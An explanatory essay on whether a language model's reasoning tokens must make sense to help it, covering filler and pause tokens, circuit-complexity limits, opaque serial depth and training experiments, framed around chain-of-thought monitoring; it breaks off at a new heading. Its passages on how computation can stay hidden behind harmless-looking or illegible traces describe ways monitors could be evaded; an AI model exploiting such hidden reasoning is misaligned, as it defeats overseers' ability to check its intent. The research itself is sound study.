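# Whether a language model's reasoning tokens must make sense to improve its answers

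## How intermediate text can affect an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It often answers a hard question better if it first writes some text of its own, usually something that looks like a worked solution. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. The natural explanation is that good steps lead to good answers, as they do on paper. Extra text also lets the network do more computation before it answers, and it changes the kind of answer the model is likely to produce. Neither of these effects obviously requires the text to make sense. Researchers have replaced reasoning traces with rows of dots, scrambled words and solutions to other problems to find out how much of the benefit remains.

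The question matters to anyone who reads a trace as evidence of how a model reasons, especially developers who automatically scan traces for signs of intent to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this practice. If the words don't produce the answer, they can look harmless while the computation that does produce it stays hidden. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this way of observing models as fragile.

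### One token at a time

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers learned in training. The network turns the sequence of embeddings into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass and yields one new token. The same loop produces both the reasoning and the answer. It continues until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in *Speech and Language Processing*.

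Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. They usually have from 12 to 96 layers or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of an earlier draft of the same book. At every token position, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding and which each layer adds to. Jurafsky and Martin credit this view of transformers to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The main components that add to the vector are feedforward networks, which work on one position at a time, and attention, which brings in information from other positions.

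In each attention layer, the network uses the output of the layer below to compute a query, a key and a value vector at each position. To update a position, it compares that position's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the corresponding values. So within a forward pass, information can move to later positions and higher layers, but not to earlier positions or lower layers.

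After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into probabilities. The software picks a token, and its embedding enters the first layer at the next position. Korbak and colleagues point out that this is the only way information can get from later layers back to earlier ones. *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes chain of thought as feeding back the information of a single discrete token. That is little information, since a choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector behind that choice held hundreds or thousands of numbers. Even so, writing tokens lets the network apply many more layers in sequence. A network with 32 layers that answers at once can apply only those 32 between question and answer. If it first writes ten tokens, each of which depends on the one before, the path can run through 352 layers.

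The software stores the keys and values of earlier positions in the KV cache so that each new pass has to process only the newest token. The cache holds nothing that the network could not recompute identically from the tokens. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) make this point in *State over Tokens* and conclude that the tokens are the state of the computation, the only thing that persists from one pass to the next. If M is the network and Sₖ the sequence after k steps, then Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where ⊕ appends the new token. They compare this process to a person working alone on a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to the board between resets. This person would write down intermediate results, possibly in a private shorthand, and leave out most of the mental arithmetic.

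### How models come to write traces

Users first got traces by prompting the model with a few solved examples that included the steps, which the model then imitated. Developers now train models to write traces by default, largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a math problem, and writes a trace followed by an answer. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the whole sequence, including the trace, more likely if the program finds the answer correct and less likely if it finds the answer wrong.

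This outcome-based scheme does not grade the trace, so a derivation with a false step earns full reward if the right answer follows it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* against describing these tokens as thoughts, stress that the procedure does not guarantee a correct trace. Korbak and colleagues are much more hopeful about traces but describe the training in nearly the same way. They say it shapes the trace only through its contribution to a rewarded answer, much as it shapes the network's internal activations.

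Reasoning traces mostly read like English. Korbak and colleagues attribute this to a "natural language prior", meaning that a model that has learned to predict human text tends to use words roughly as people do. Some models have drifted away from this under reinforcement learning. Developers can also change the trace, either directly, by rewarding short or valid steps, or unintentionally, by training the model's final answers to please a rater. The same weights produce both the answer and the trace, so the style of one can carry over to the other.

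### Three ways that extra tokens can help

Intermediate tokens are all the tokens between the question and the final answer, whatever they contain and whether the model produced them or an experimenter typed them in. A model might, for example, be unable to reliably calculate 27 × 4 + 15, which is 123, in one forward pass.

Intermediate tokens can carry a result. To compute 27 × 4 + 15, a model can first write "108", the value of 27 × 4. On the next pass that number is present at the first layer, and only 108 + 15 is left to compute. The benefit depends on which token is in the sequence. If someone replaced 108 with 109, a network that relied on it would get 124. But the token need not represent the same value to the network as it does to a reader. Levy and colleagues imagine a function that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) but adds ten to each before writing it down and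 subtracts ten when reading it back. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and works as well as before. In the example above, such a function would write 118 instead of 108.

Extra tokens also give the network more positions at which to compute. If a row of dots separates 27 × 4 + 15 from its answer, the dots contain no information about the numbers, but the network runs all its layers at every dot, and attention gives each of those positions access to the question. The network could compute 20 × 4 = 80 at one dot and, in the same layers, 7 × 4 = 28 at the next. The last position could then use both results to add 80, 28 and 15. Identical dots can do different jobs because the network also receives information about each token's place in the sequence. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gives the same account of filler, in which the tokens are irrelevant but the hidden representations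 at their positions can still feed later tokens. Because none of these results re-enter at the first layer, the dots allow more calculations in parallel but not a longer sequence of dependent steps. Theorists have made this limit exact.

The whiteboard analogy doesn't capture this well, since a dot on the board is no use to someone who has just lost their memory. Levy and colleagues grant that each token adds a small, fixed amount of capacity, whatever the token is, but they treat this as minor. Whether it is minor depends on the task and on what the model has learned. The architecture allows the division of labour in the example above, but a particular model may not have learned it.

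Finally, intermediate text can act as a cue, changing how the model answers without contributing to the calculation. A model asked for the sum straight away might give a round guess, write a sentence that never reaches a number, or add before it multiplies and get 513. If the solution to a different sum, such as "13 × 5 = 65, 65 + 20 = 85", comes before the answer, the model may multiply first and end with just a number, even though that solution doesn't help calculate the original sum. Jurafsky and Martin report something similar about solved examples in prompts, which seem to help mainly by demonstrating the task and the output format. Examples with wrong answers can still help. A cue can also do harm if it leads the model away from the answer format that the grader expects.

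An ordinary trace has all of these effects at once. For example, "First, 27 × 4 = 108" states an intermediate result, occupies several positions, and makes careful working more likely to follow. The improvement from ordinary traces therefore doesn't show how much each effect contributes. Nonsense text can help separate the effects because it removes some and keeps others, though which ones it removes depends on the kind of nonsense.

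### Four things called gibberish

People writing about this subject use "gibberish" and "meaningless tokens" for very different kinds of text. The table shows what four of these kinds might look like for the same sum.

| Kind of text | Example for 27 × 4 + 15 | Information about this problem | Readable to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filler tokens | . . . . . . | None | Nothing to read |
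| Shuffled trace | 4 108 = 27 × | Yes, minus the order | In part |
| Swapped trace | 13 × 5 = 65, 65 + 20 = 85 | None, except by coincidence | Yes |
| Illegible trace | 118 (for 108) | Possibly all of it | No |

Filler tokens are a fixed sequence that is the same for every problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from one to twenty. A pause token is a filler symbol that developers add to the vocabulary and use in training. Pfau and colleagues also count repeating the question as filler, but that is better treated separately because the repeated text differs from problem to problem. The length of the filler must also be fixed, because a model that chose how many dots to write could encode information in the count. Tokens fixed in both content and length cannot carry a result, so any benefit must come from the added positions or from a cue.

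A shuffled trace is a reasoning trace with some or all of its tokens in random order. It looks like nonsense, but it still contains intermediate results such as 108, and attention can find a token at any position. If a model does well with shuffled traces, that is evidence that the order of the tokens matters little, but not that their content matters little.

A swapped trace is a well-formed trace from a different problem. Every line makes sense, and a reader who did not check the numbers might notice nothing wrong. The trace contains no results for the problem at hand, but it can still help considerably as a cue because it shows the method and the format. It can also mislead a model that copies its numbers, since they are wrong for this problem.

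Text that varies with the problem may help in any of these ways, including by carrying results, even if people cannot follow it. Examples are the 118 in the table and a trace full of odd words and fragments. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle give its tokens meanings that people cannot decode. Their central claim is that transformers must use the trace as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand the trace by default. The need for some working memory follows from the architecture, but readability depends on how developers train models. So when a model reasons successfully in text that looks like noise, the content of that text may still account for all of the benefit.

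### Legible, valid, faithful

Three properties of a trace are easy to run together, and a trace can have any one of them without the others.

Legibility is whether a person, or another model standing in for one, can follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade it from 0 (totally unintelligible) to 4 (totally understandable). A trace in a different language from the prompt also gets 0, because they care whether the person who asked the question can follow it. The scale ignores correctness, so a confused trace that tries wrong approaches can score 4. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Dots score 0 for coverage, but an unreadable trace can get full marks if an expert who decoded it would find every necessary step.

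A trace is valid if it is a correct derivation for the problem it accompanies. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the prompt and the intermediate tokens together lead to the solution in some logical way. A program can check this mechanically if the traces have a strict enough form. For the problem 27 × 4 + 15, the trace "27 × 4 = 112, 112 + 15 = 123" is legible and ends on the right answer, but both of its steps are false. A trace swapped in from another problem is invalid here, even if it is valid for its own problem.

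A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer. If a model writes "27 × 4 = 108, 108 + 15 = 123" but the network had already arrived at 123 before it wrote anything, the trace is legible and valid, but it is a false explanation of how the model got the answer. Emmons and colleagues hold that researchers can't measure faithfulness directly and have to infer it from indirect tests, because nobody can yet fully interpret a network's internal computation. Even a trace that the network does rely on may omit most of the computation. For example, a reader can't tell from a written 108 whether the network computed 20 × 4 + 7 × 4 or 25 × 4 + 2 × 4.

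Showing that invalid traces help a model therefore does not establish whether its ordinary traces are faithful. An illegible trace could still be a faithful record for anyone who knew how to decode it.

### The no-trace baseline

Suppose researchers replace a model's traces with nonsense and the model still solves 70% of the problems. This result doesn't show whether the sense of the text matters unless we also know the same model's score with no intermediate tokens. If that score is also 70%, the nonsense didn't help, and the ordinary traces may not have helped much either on problems that easy. If it is 85%, the nonsense did harm. There is a benefit to explain only if the score is clearly below 70%, say 40%.

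The no-trace baseline is the accuracy without intermediate tokens, and the uplift is the accuracy with them minus that baseline, here 30 percentage points. Pfau and colleagues call the no-trace condition "immediate answer", and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the term zero-chain-of-thought baseline. The comparison should also include accuracy with ordinary traces. If that is 95%, nonsense recovers 30 of the 55 points that a normal trace adds, and the remaining 25 are a first estimate of the accuracy lost when nonsense replaces the normal trace.

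A model trained only on problems with traces may do badly without one just because it was never trained to answer that way. The baseline is then too low, and the uplift too high. For a model trained on nonsense traces, a fair baseline is a second model trained the same way on the same problems, but without traces.

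## What theory says tokens without content can and cannot do

Complexity theory sets limits on how much filler tokens could help any network, however well trained. Researchers derive these limits by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple operations called gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how long the circuit would take if every gate ran as soon as its inputs were ready. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) consider circuits a good match because a transformer also does a lot of work in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

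### Four classes of problems

The theory concerns what happens as inputs get longer. A problem belongs to AC0, TC0 or NC1 if circuits of the permitted kind can solve it at every input length n with a polynomial number of gates, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Class | What it permits | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC0 | Fixed depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Does a string of bits contain two 1s in a row? |
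| TC0 | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC1 | Gates with at most two inputs; depth that grows with the logarithm of n | Where is a marked cup after n shuffles of five cups? |
| P | Anything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Does a given fact follow from a list of if-then rules? |

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, since no AC0 circuit can tell whether the number of 1s in a long string is odd. Most believe that NC1 is larger than TC0 and that P is larger than NC1, but nobody has proved either. Several of the results below depend on these assumptions.

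*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC0. These proofs assume logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits the network uses for each number grows with the logarithm of the text's length, to roughly 20 bits for a million tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the limit drops to AC0 if the number of bits stays constant.

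### More room at the same depth

Filler tokens do not let a transformer solve problems outside TC0 if their number is polynomial in the input length n. Pfau and colleagues show this by noting that a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can simulate the transformer on any input. Filler only makes the input longer, say n³ tokens instead of n. The circuit must then be larger, but its depth stays the same and its size is still polynomial in n, because a polynomial in n³ is also a polynomial in n.

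*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Whether they could solve all of them had been an open question. The proof uses a known equivalence between TC0 and logical formulas about positions in a string, built from phrases like "there is a position", "for every position" and "for most pairs of positions". If a formula has k variables and the input has length n, nᵏ filler tokens are enough to give each assignment of positions to variables its own token. The network evaluates the formula for each assignment at that assignment's token, and each further level of nesting takes one more layer. The proof assumes logarithmic precision and an idealised attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions and ignores all others. It also assumes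 that each layer can pick out part of the residual stream before normalising it, which standard transformers don't quite do.

This result doesn't show that the network needs the filler, because a transformer without it might also reach all of TC0. London and Kanade (2025) prove a strict gain for weaker networks in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*. Their transformers have a fixed number of layers, a constant number of bits per number and logarithmic width (the vector at each position has a length proportional to log n). These networks compute exactly AC0 with polynomially many pause tokens, and strictly less without any.

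London and Kanade show that pause tokens are enough for AC0 by letting each one stand for a gate or a wire of a circuit. The positional encodings, the vectors that mark each token's position, hold the wiring diagram. Two transformer layers then reproduce one layer of the circuit. The first copies values along the wires, and the second combines them at the gates. London and Kanade then count gates to show that the networks cannot solve every problem in AC0 without pause tokens. Circuits whose size is some fixed power of n can imitate all of these networks, but some problems in AC0 need more gates.

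The strict gain holds if designers can choose the weights separately for each input length. If a single efficient procedure must generate the weights for all lengths, London and Kanade can prove a gain only at a fixed number of layers and with more than polynomially many pause tokens. At logarithmic precision, they prove that padded transformers compute exactly TC0, but they can't prove any gain over unpadded ones because mathematicians know very little about which problems need large TC0 circuits. Pfau and colleagues conjecture that filler is likely to help at logarithmic precision too.

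### Three numbers that sum to zero

Suppose a question lists the digits 2, 7, 4 and 9 and asks whether any three of them sum to a multiple of 10. Six dots follow the question, one for each pair of digits.

| Dot | Pair | Sum modulo 10 | Digit needed | Is it elsewhere in the list? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 7 | 9 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 6 | 4 | No, only in the pair itself |
| 3 | 2, 9 | 1 | 9 | No, only in the pair itself |
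| 4 | 7, 4 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| 5 | 7, 9 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | 4, 9 | 3 | 7 | Yes |

In one layer, attention brings the two digits of each pair to their dot, where the network adds them. In the next layer, the network searches the list at every dot for the digit that would complete the sum. It then checks at the last position whether there was a match at any dot. Here 7 + 4 + 9 = 20, so the answer is yes. A list of 100 numbers has 161,700 possible triples and needs 4,950 dots, one for each pair, but the network still finishes in three steps because it processes all the pairs at the same time.

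Pfau and colleagues used a harder version in which every item is a tuple of digits and the sum must be zero in each place. With single digits, each item has only ten possible values, and a small network can solve the problem without filler.

They also describe more generally which problems filler should help with. Written as a formula, the question is

∃i ∃j ∃k : xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10), with i, j and k all different.

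The symbol ∃ means "there exists". It is a quantifier, as is "for all", and a formula's quantifier depth is the number of quantifiers nested inside one another, which is three here. Filler should help when this depth is greater than two. Attention already compares every position with every other, which handles two variables, but a third variable requires somewhere to store results about pairs. With suitable positional encodings, nᵏ filler tokens are enough for any problem of quantifier depth k. About n²/2 are enough for the three-number problem because attention handles the third number.

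A list of 1,000 items needs about half a million filler dots for the pairs, and the general method for depth three would use a billion. Pfau and colleagues describe their argument that a network needs filler for such problems as heuristic, so this claim is less secure than the claim that filler is enough. They cite a capacity estimate by Sanford and colleagues which suggests that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 numbers without filler, but they consider that estimate unrealistically generous.

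### Composing a list of permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a set of objects. For example, five cups might start in the order ABCDE and be rearranged by a list of instructions, each of which is either "swap the first two" or "move the last one to the front". The list swap, move, swap, move produces BACDE, then EBACD, then BEACD, then DBEAC. If a model writes down each arrangement, every step is easy because it only has to read the latest arrangement and apply one instruction to it.

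With filler, the network can't write down any arrangement. It can still save time by combining instructions, because two in a row amount to one rearrangement. It could merge instructions 1 and 2 at one group of dots and 3 and 4 at another, then merge the results in later layers. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 instructions take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Extra dots don't reduce the number of rounds, so a network with a fixed number of layers runs out of layers if the list is long enough.

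A cleverer method might avoid the rounds. One exists for adding a long list of numbers modulo 7, because majority gates can count everything at once. Nobody has found one for composing permutations of five objects, and finding one would be surprising because a 1986 theorem by Barrington, which Li and colleagues use, shows that this problem is NC1-complete. A fixed-depth solution to it would therefore yield one for every problem in NC1. If transformers with polynomially many filler tokens could compose five-object permutations at every length, TC0 would equal NC1.

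Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task. Models that answered without a trace mostly scored about 20%, chance level with five possible answers, while models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements did well. A trace also gives a model more to learn from during training, so the models without one were also trained to predict the same arrangements, but couldn't read them back as input. Richer training data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. Li and colleagues did not try filler on this task, so the prediction that dots would fail here rests on the theory.

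### What a written token adds

When a model that is tracking the cups writes EBACD, its first layer can use that arrangement on the next pass. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. A dot carries no result forward, because it is the same whatever the network has just computed. This is true even if the model produces the dots itself, one forward pass at a time, since the network would have computed exactly the same thing if the software had appended them all in advance and processed them in parallel.

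So a token adds serial depth only if it depends on the problem. A swapped trace also adds none, because it would be the same whatever the question was.

With tokens that do depend on the problem, transformers become much more powerful. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that t written tokens are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If TIME(t) stands for the problems that such a machine solves in about t steps and CoT(t) for those that a transformer solves with about t written tokens, then

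TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

apart from logarithmic factors on the right. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) restates the same bounds. A number of tokens proportional to n is enough for the cups, and polynomially many tokens take transformers to exactly P. The simulation assumes logarithmic precision, idealised attention that looks only at earlier positions, and a slightly modified normalisation. Li and colleagues prove a similar result with a constant number of bits per number and vectors of logarithmic length. In their setting, T written tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates.

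Very short traces hardly help. A transformer with constant-bit precision that writes a number of tokens proportional to log n can still solve only problems in AC0. Li and colleagues explain that so few tokens can form only polynomially many traces, so a fixed-depth circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. For example, ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 form only 1,024 traces.

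None of this requires text that people can read. In Li and colleagues' construction, the model writes the output of each gate in turn, producing a string like 0110100 that means nothing without the circuit diagram. Or suppose a network tracking the cups has one token for each of the 120 possible arrangements. An engineer could replace these tokens with 120 arbitrary symbols and relabel the network's input and output tables to match, and every computation in between would stay the same. But a serial problem requires text that varies with the problem, so the network would lose its extra depth if the engineer used one symbol for all 120 arrangements.

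A network can even gain depth without text. In their paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal let the network run the same block of layers repeatedly, which they call looping. The network can solve every problem in NC1, including the cups, when it has filler for the extra positions and a number of loops proportional to log n for the extra rounds.

### Opaque serial depth

The complexity classes describe growth and don't measure how much serial work a particular model can do before it has to write something. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through a point people can interpret, such as a token in a readable trace. They measure length in elementary operations, each on at most two numbers. Adding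 n numbers, for example, has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because many pairs can be added at once. Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a network is generally infeasible, so they calculate upper bounds on the depth.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds on depth are 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence. Doubling the length of the sequence with dots therefore adds only 20, so filler hardly changes the bound. The bounds are large because they count very small operations, mostly the sums inside matrix multiplications, and not reasoning steps.

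Larger models are not always deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a depth of only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which has 91 billion parameters but uses a small part of them for each token. They infer that this design probably lowers depth, although the model they chose also has only 28 layers.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the definition and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a sequence of S tokens:

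depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. They find no open-source model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, and only slow growth in recent years. Such figures are comparable only if the same method produced them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), for example, gives an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a newer Google model. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on remarks like one that Sheffield and colleagues quote from OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

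Other architectures could increase opaque depth far more than filler does. If a model feeds its final vectors back into the first layer instead of writing tokens, its opaque depth is multiplied by the number of such steps. DiffusionGemma refines a block of text over as many as 48 rounds, and its opaque depth depends on whether people can interpret the intermediate drafts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives a depth of 23,571 if they can, and up to about 48 times as much if they can't. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

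The two definitions treat ordinary tokens differently once they become illegible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user judge which points are interpretable. If nobody could read the trace of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, its tokens would no longer interrupt the path, and the bound for 1,000 such tokens would rise from under 12,000 to over 11 million. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as an interruption as long as the model learned its vocabulary from human-readable material and nobody has deliberately repurposed the tokens, even if reinforcement learning has since made the trace illegible. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate the depth before training. As they acknowledge, a low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning.

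### From theorems to trained models

A proof that transformers can solve a problem with filler shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. London and Kanade write a complete circuit diagram into the positional encodings, whereas a trained model would have to learn both the circuit and how to lay it out across identical tokens. Pfau and colleagues add that ordinary reasoning text is a poor guide to parallel methods, because people adapt each step to the result of the previous one. A model trained on this text learns serial methods, which it can't carry out over filler. In both groups' experiments, small models learned to use filler only with extra supervision that pointed them to a parallel method.

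Results about what transformers cannot do carry over better to trained models, since they hold for all weights. But they rule out only exact solutions that work at every input length, and real problems are short. If merging two permutations took four layers, an 80-layer network could fit twenty rounds of merging. Each round halves the list, so the network could in principle handle about a million instructions without writing down any intermediate arrangement. Filler could therefore help a large model with a serial problem of ordinary size without contradicting any theorem.

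The theorems also compare the best possible networks of each type, while an experimenter has one particular network, which may perform well below what its architecture permits. Fixed text can improve such a network's answers purely as a cue, so the improvement alone does not show that the network is computing something at the positions of that text.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. In a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model that wrote a row of dots did no better than one that answered directly. Li and colleagues say their theory explains this result. It may, if the problems needed more serial steps than the network had layers. But a model that hasn't been trained to use dots could also fail on a problem that splits perfectly into independent parts.

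## Training models to use tokens that mean nothing to people

Several groups have trained models on intermediate tokens that mean nothing to people. Some used filler or pause tokens, which are the same for every problem. Others used invented symbols or raw vectors, which vary with the problem and can carry results from one step to the next. The best-known experiments of both kinds date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are tiny by current standards. They are now mainly of historical interest as demonstrations that such training can work.

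### Dots in place of sums

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues trained a network on the harder version of the three-number problem, in which three items must sum to a multiple of ten in every digit place. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, for example, the last three items qualify, since 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. The network was a scaled-down version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, with four layers, 34 million parameters and random starting weights.

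In half of the training examples, a trace between the list and the answer showed the sum of every pair, such as 70 for 05 and 75, or 27 for 05 and 22. For the last pair, 22 and 13, the trace also showed 75 as the item that completes the sum. In the other half, dots replaced the whole trace. Pfau and colleagues then tested the model on problems with only dots between the list and the answer.

With six items of three digits each, models learned the task with or without dots. With twelve items, the model with dots still got 100%. A model that answered immediately got 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random, even though it had five times as many training steps. Longer items had a similar effect to longer lists. With eight items, dots helped only when each item had at least six digits, but with ten items, three digits were enough.

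Differences in training data probably don't explain the gap in the twelve-item test. The models without dots had trained only on questions and answers, so they had less to learn from than models that also saw traces. But when Pfau and colleagues varied the number of digits, they trained the models without dots on traces too, though of a different kind, and the gap still appeared.

Pfau and colleagues also checked whether the network computes anything useful at the dots. They froze all but the last attention layer of a model trained on 14-item problems with 184 dots, then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% at about 60% of them. This is roughly what an efficient method would need, because 14 items form only 91 pairs. The retrained layer might have solved the problem itself, so they repeated the test on lists of ten single digits,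 which a model can solve without filler. The retrained layer needed only 2% of the dots to reach 100% accuracy on these lists. The last layer therefore seems to have relied on results that earlier layers had computed at the dots in the harder problem.

The model learned to use the dots only when it also trained on traces. Models that trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on the 14-item problems in all three runs, no better than without filler. The kind of trace mattered too. Pfau and colleagues also wrote traces closer to how a person might work, looking for three items that sum to zero in the first digit place and checking the other places only for those. Each step in these traces depends on the result of an earlier one, which dots can't reproduce because they add no serial depth. In eight of nine runs with these traces, the model did not learn to use the dots. In the remaining run it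 scored above 95%, but it still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

On a second task, the model had to count the pairs that sum to zero. A transformer can normally do this without filler, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the list by shifting every digit and identified the shift only in the last token of the question. This kept the model from comparing items as it read them. The intermediate tokens repeated the disguised list with a dot after each item. Accuracy was 78.7% with an immediate answer, 93.6% with the repetition and 95.1% with a trace that wrote out the original items. Each figure is the best of five runs. The repeated list contains no worked results, though it is not strictly filler. The extra positions therefore produced about nine-tenths of the trace's improvement over an immediate answer.

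### Parity with two layers

London and Kanade got a similar result in 2025 when they trained a two-layer transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. They had no proof that pause tokens help at logarithmic precision, so they ran this experiment to test whether they help in practice. In an ordinary language model, only the last position in the string can attend to all of it, but every pause token added after the string can do so too.

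When London and Kanade trained only on the final answer, no version of the model beat chance at any length from 20 to 300 bits. They then added hints, which were extra targets for the network to predict during training. At the first pause token, the network had to predict whether the string contained at least one 1, at the second whether it contained at least two, and so on. An ordinary backward-looking model without pauses can't use these hints, because the positions before the last have access to only part of the string. It was instead trained to predict whether the number of 1s so far was odd.

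Even with hints, the backward-looking model without pauses fell to chance by 100 bits. London and Kanade also trained a model without pauses whose attention could look in both directions, and gave it the same hints as the model with pauses. It stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from limited access to the whole string. The backward-looking model with one pause token per bit did better still. London and Kanade suggest that it used the pauses as a workspace to move information more simply. Different hints may explain part of its lead over the backward-looking model without pauses, but not its lead over the two-way model.

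### Pauses in general language models

Both of these experiments used a problem chosen to suit filler. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried pause tokens on ordinary language tasks in *Think before you speak*. They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text (pretraining). For some of the models, they inserted pause tokens at random positions, making up 10% of the text. They then trained each model further on a particular task (fine-tuning), either normally or with 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer. The models never had to predict a pause, and every question in a task had the same number of pauses.

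The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter model on five of the nine tasks. Where the model was fine-tuned with pauses, the table shows the better of its scores with 10 and 50 pauses.

| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
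| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Models with pauses in both stages beat the standard model on eight of the nine tasks. Pauses in pretraining alone clearly helped on only two, so most of the gain seems to come from having pauses when the model answers rather than from a better model in general. The gain varies widely. On SQuAD it is almost 20 points, but it disappears in the smaller model. On GSM8K it is one point, about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and it almost disappears with 50 pauses. Choosing the better of two pause counts also makes the results look slightly better than they are.

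Pauses also require computation that might have improved the model if used another way. Goyal and colleagues estimate that ten pauses after a 100-token question take about as much computation as adding two layers to a 24-layer network. They argue that two more layers would not raise the SQuAD score nearly as much, but they base this on general experience with larger models rather than on a measurement.

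When the pauses were added only in fine-tuning, performance improved slightly on about five tasks and fell on GSM8K. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that standard pretraining gives a model a strong bias towards quick computation, which brief fine-tuning doesn't undo. Adding dots to a standard model's input at test time gave no gain. Removing the pauses from a model trained with them in both pretraining and fine-tuning made it much worse, so the baseline in the table is a separate model that never had pauses.

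Pretraining is by far the most expensive stage of training, so adding pauses to a finished model would be much more convenient. More recent attempts to do this have not worked. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) fine-tuned four models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with pause tokens, as a comparison for its own method. Each scored lower than its original model on all three benchmarks. Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, fell from 82.4% to 78.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

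That fall shows that pauses are a poor substitute for written working, but it doesn't show whether they are better than nothing, because the comparison has no baseline without a reasoning trace. The original model, which scored 82.4%, averaged 1,205 tokens per problem, which leaves plenty of room for written working. The model with pauses averaged 142 tokens, most of them pauses.

In 2026, Baherwani and colleagues tried more directly to train a far larger model, Qwen3-235B, to benefit from filler, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The training changed which filler the model preferred but produced no benefit that lasted at test time. There is good evidence that a transformer can learn to use meaningless tokens, but all the clear successes come from small models that either had pause tokens throughout pretraining or learned one artificial task with step-by-step targets for parallel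 computation.

### Vectors in place of words

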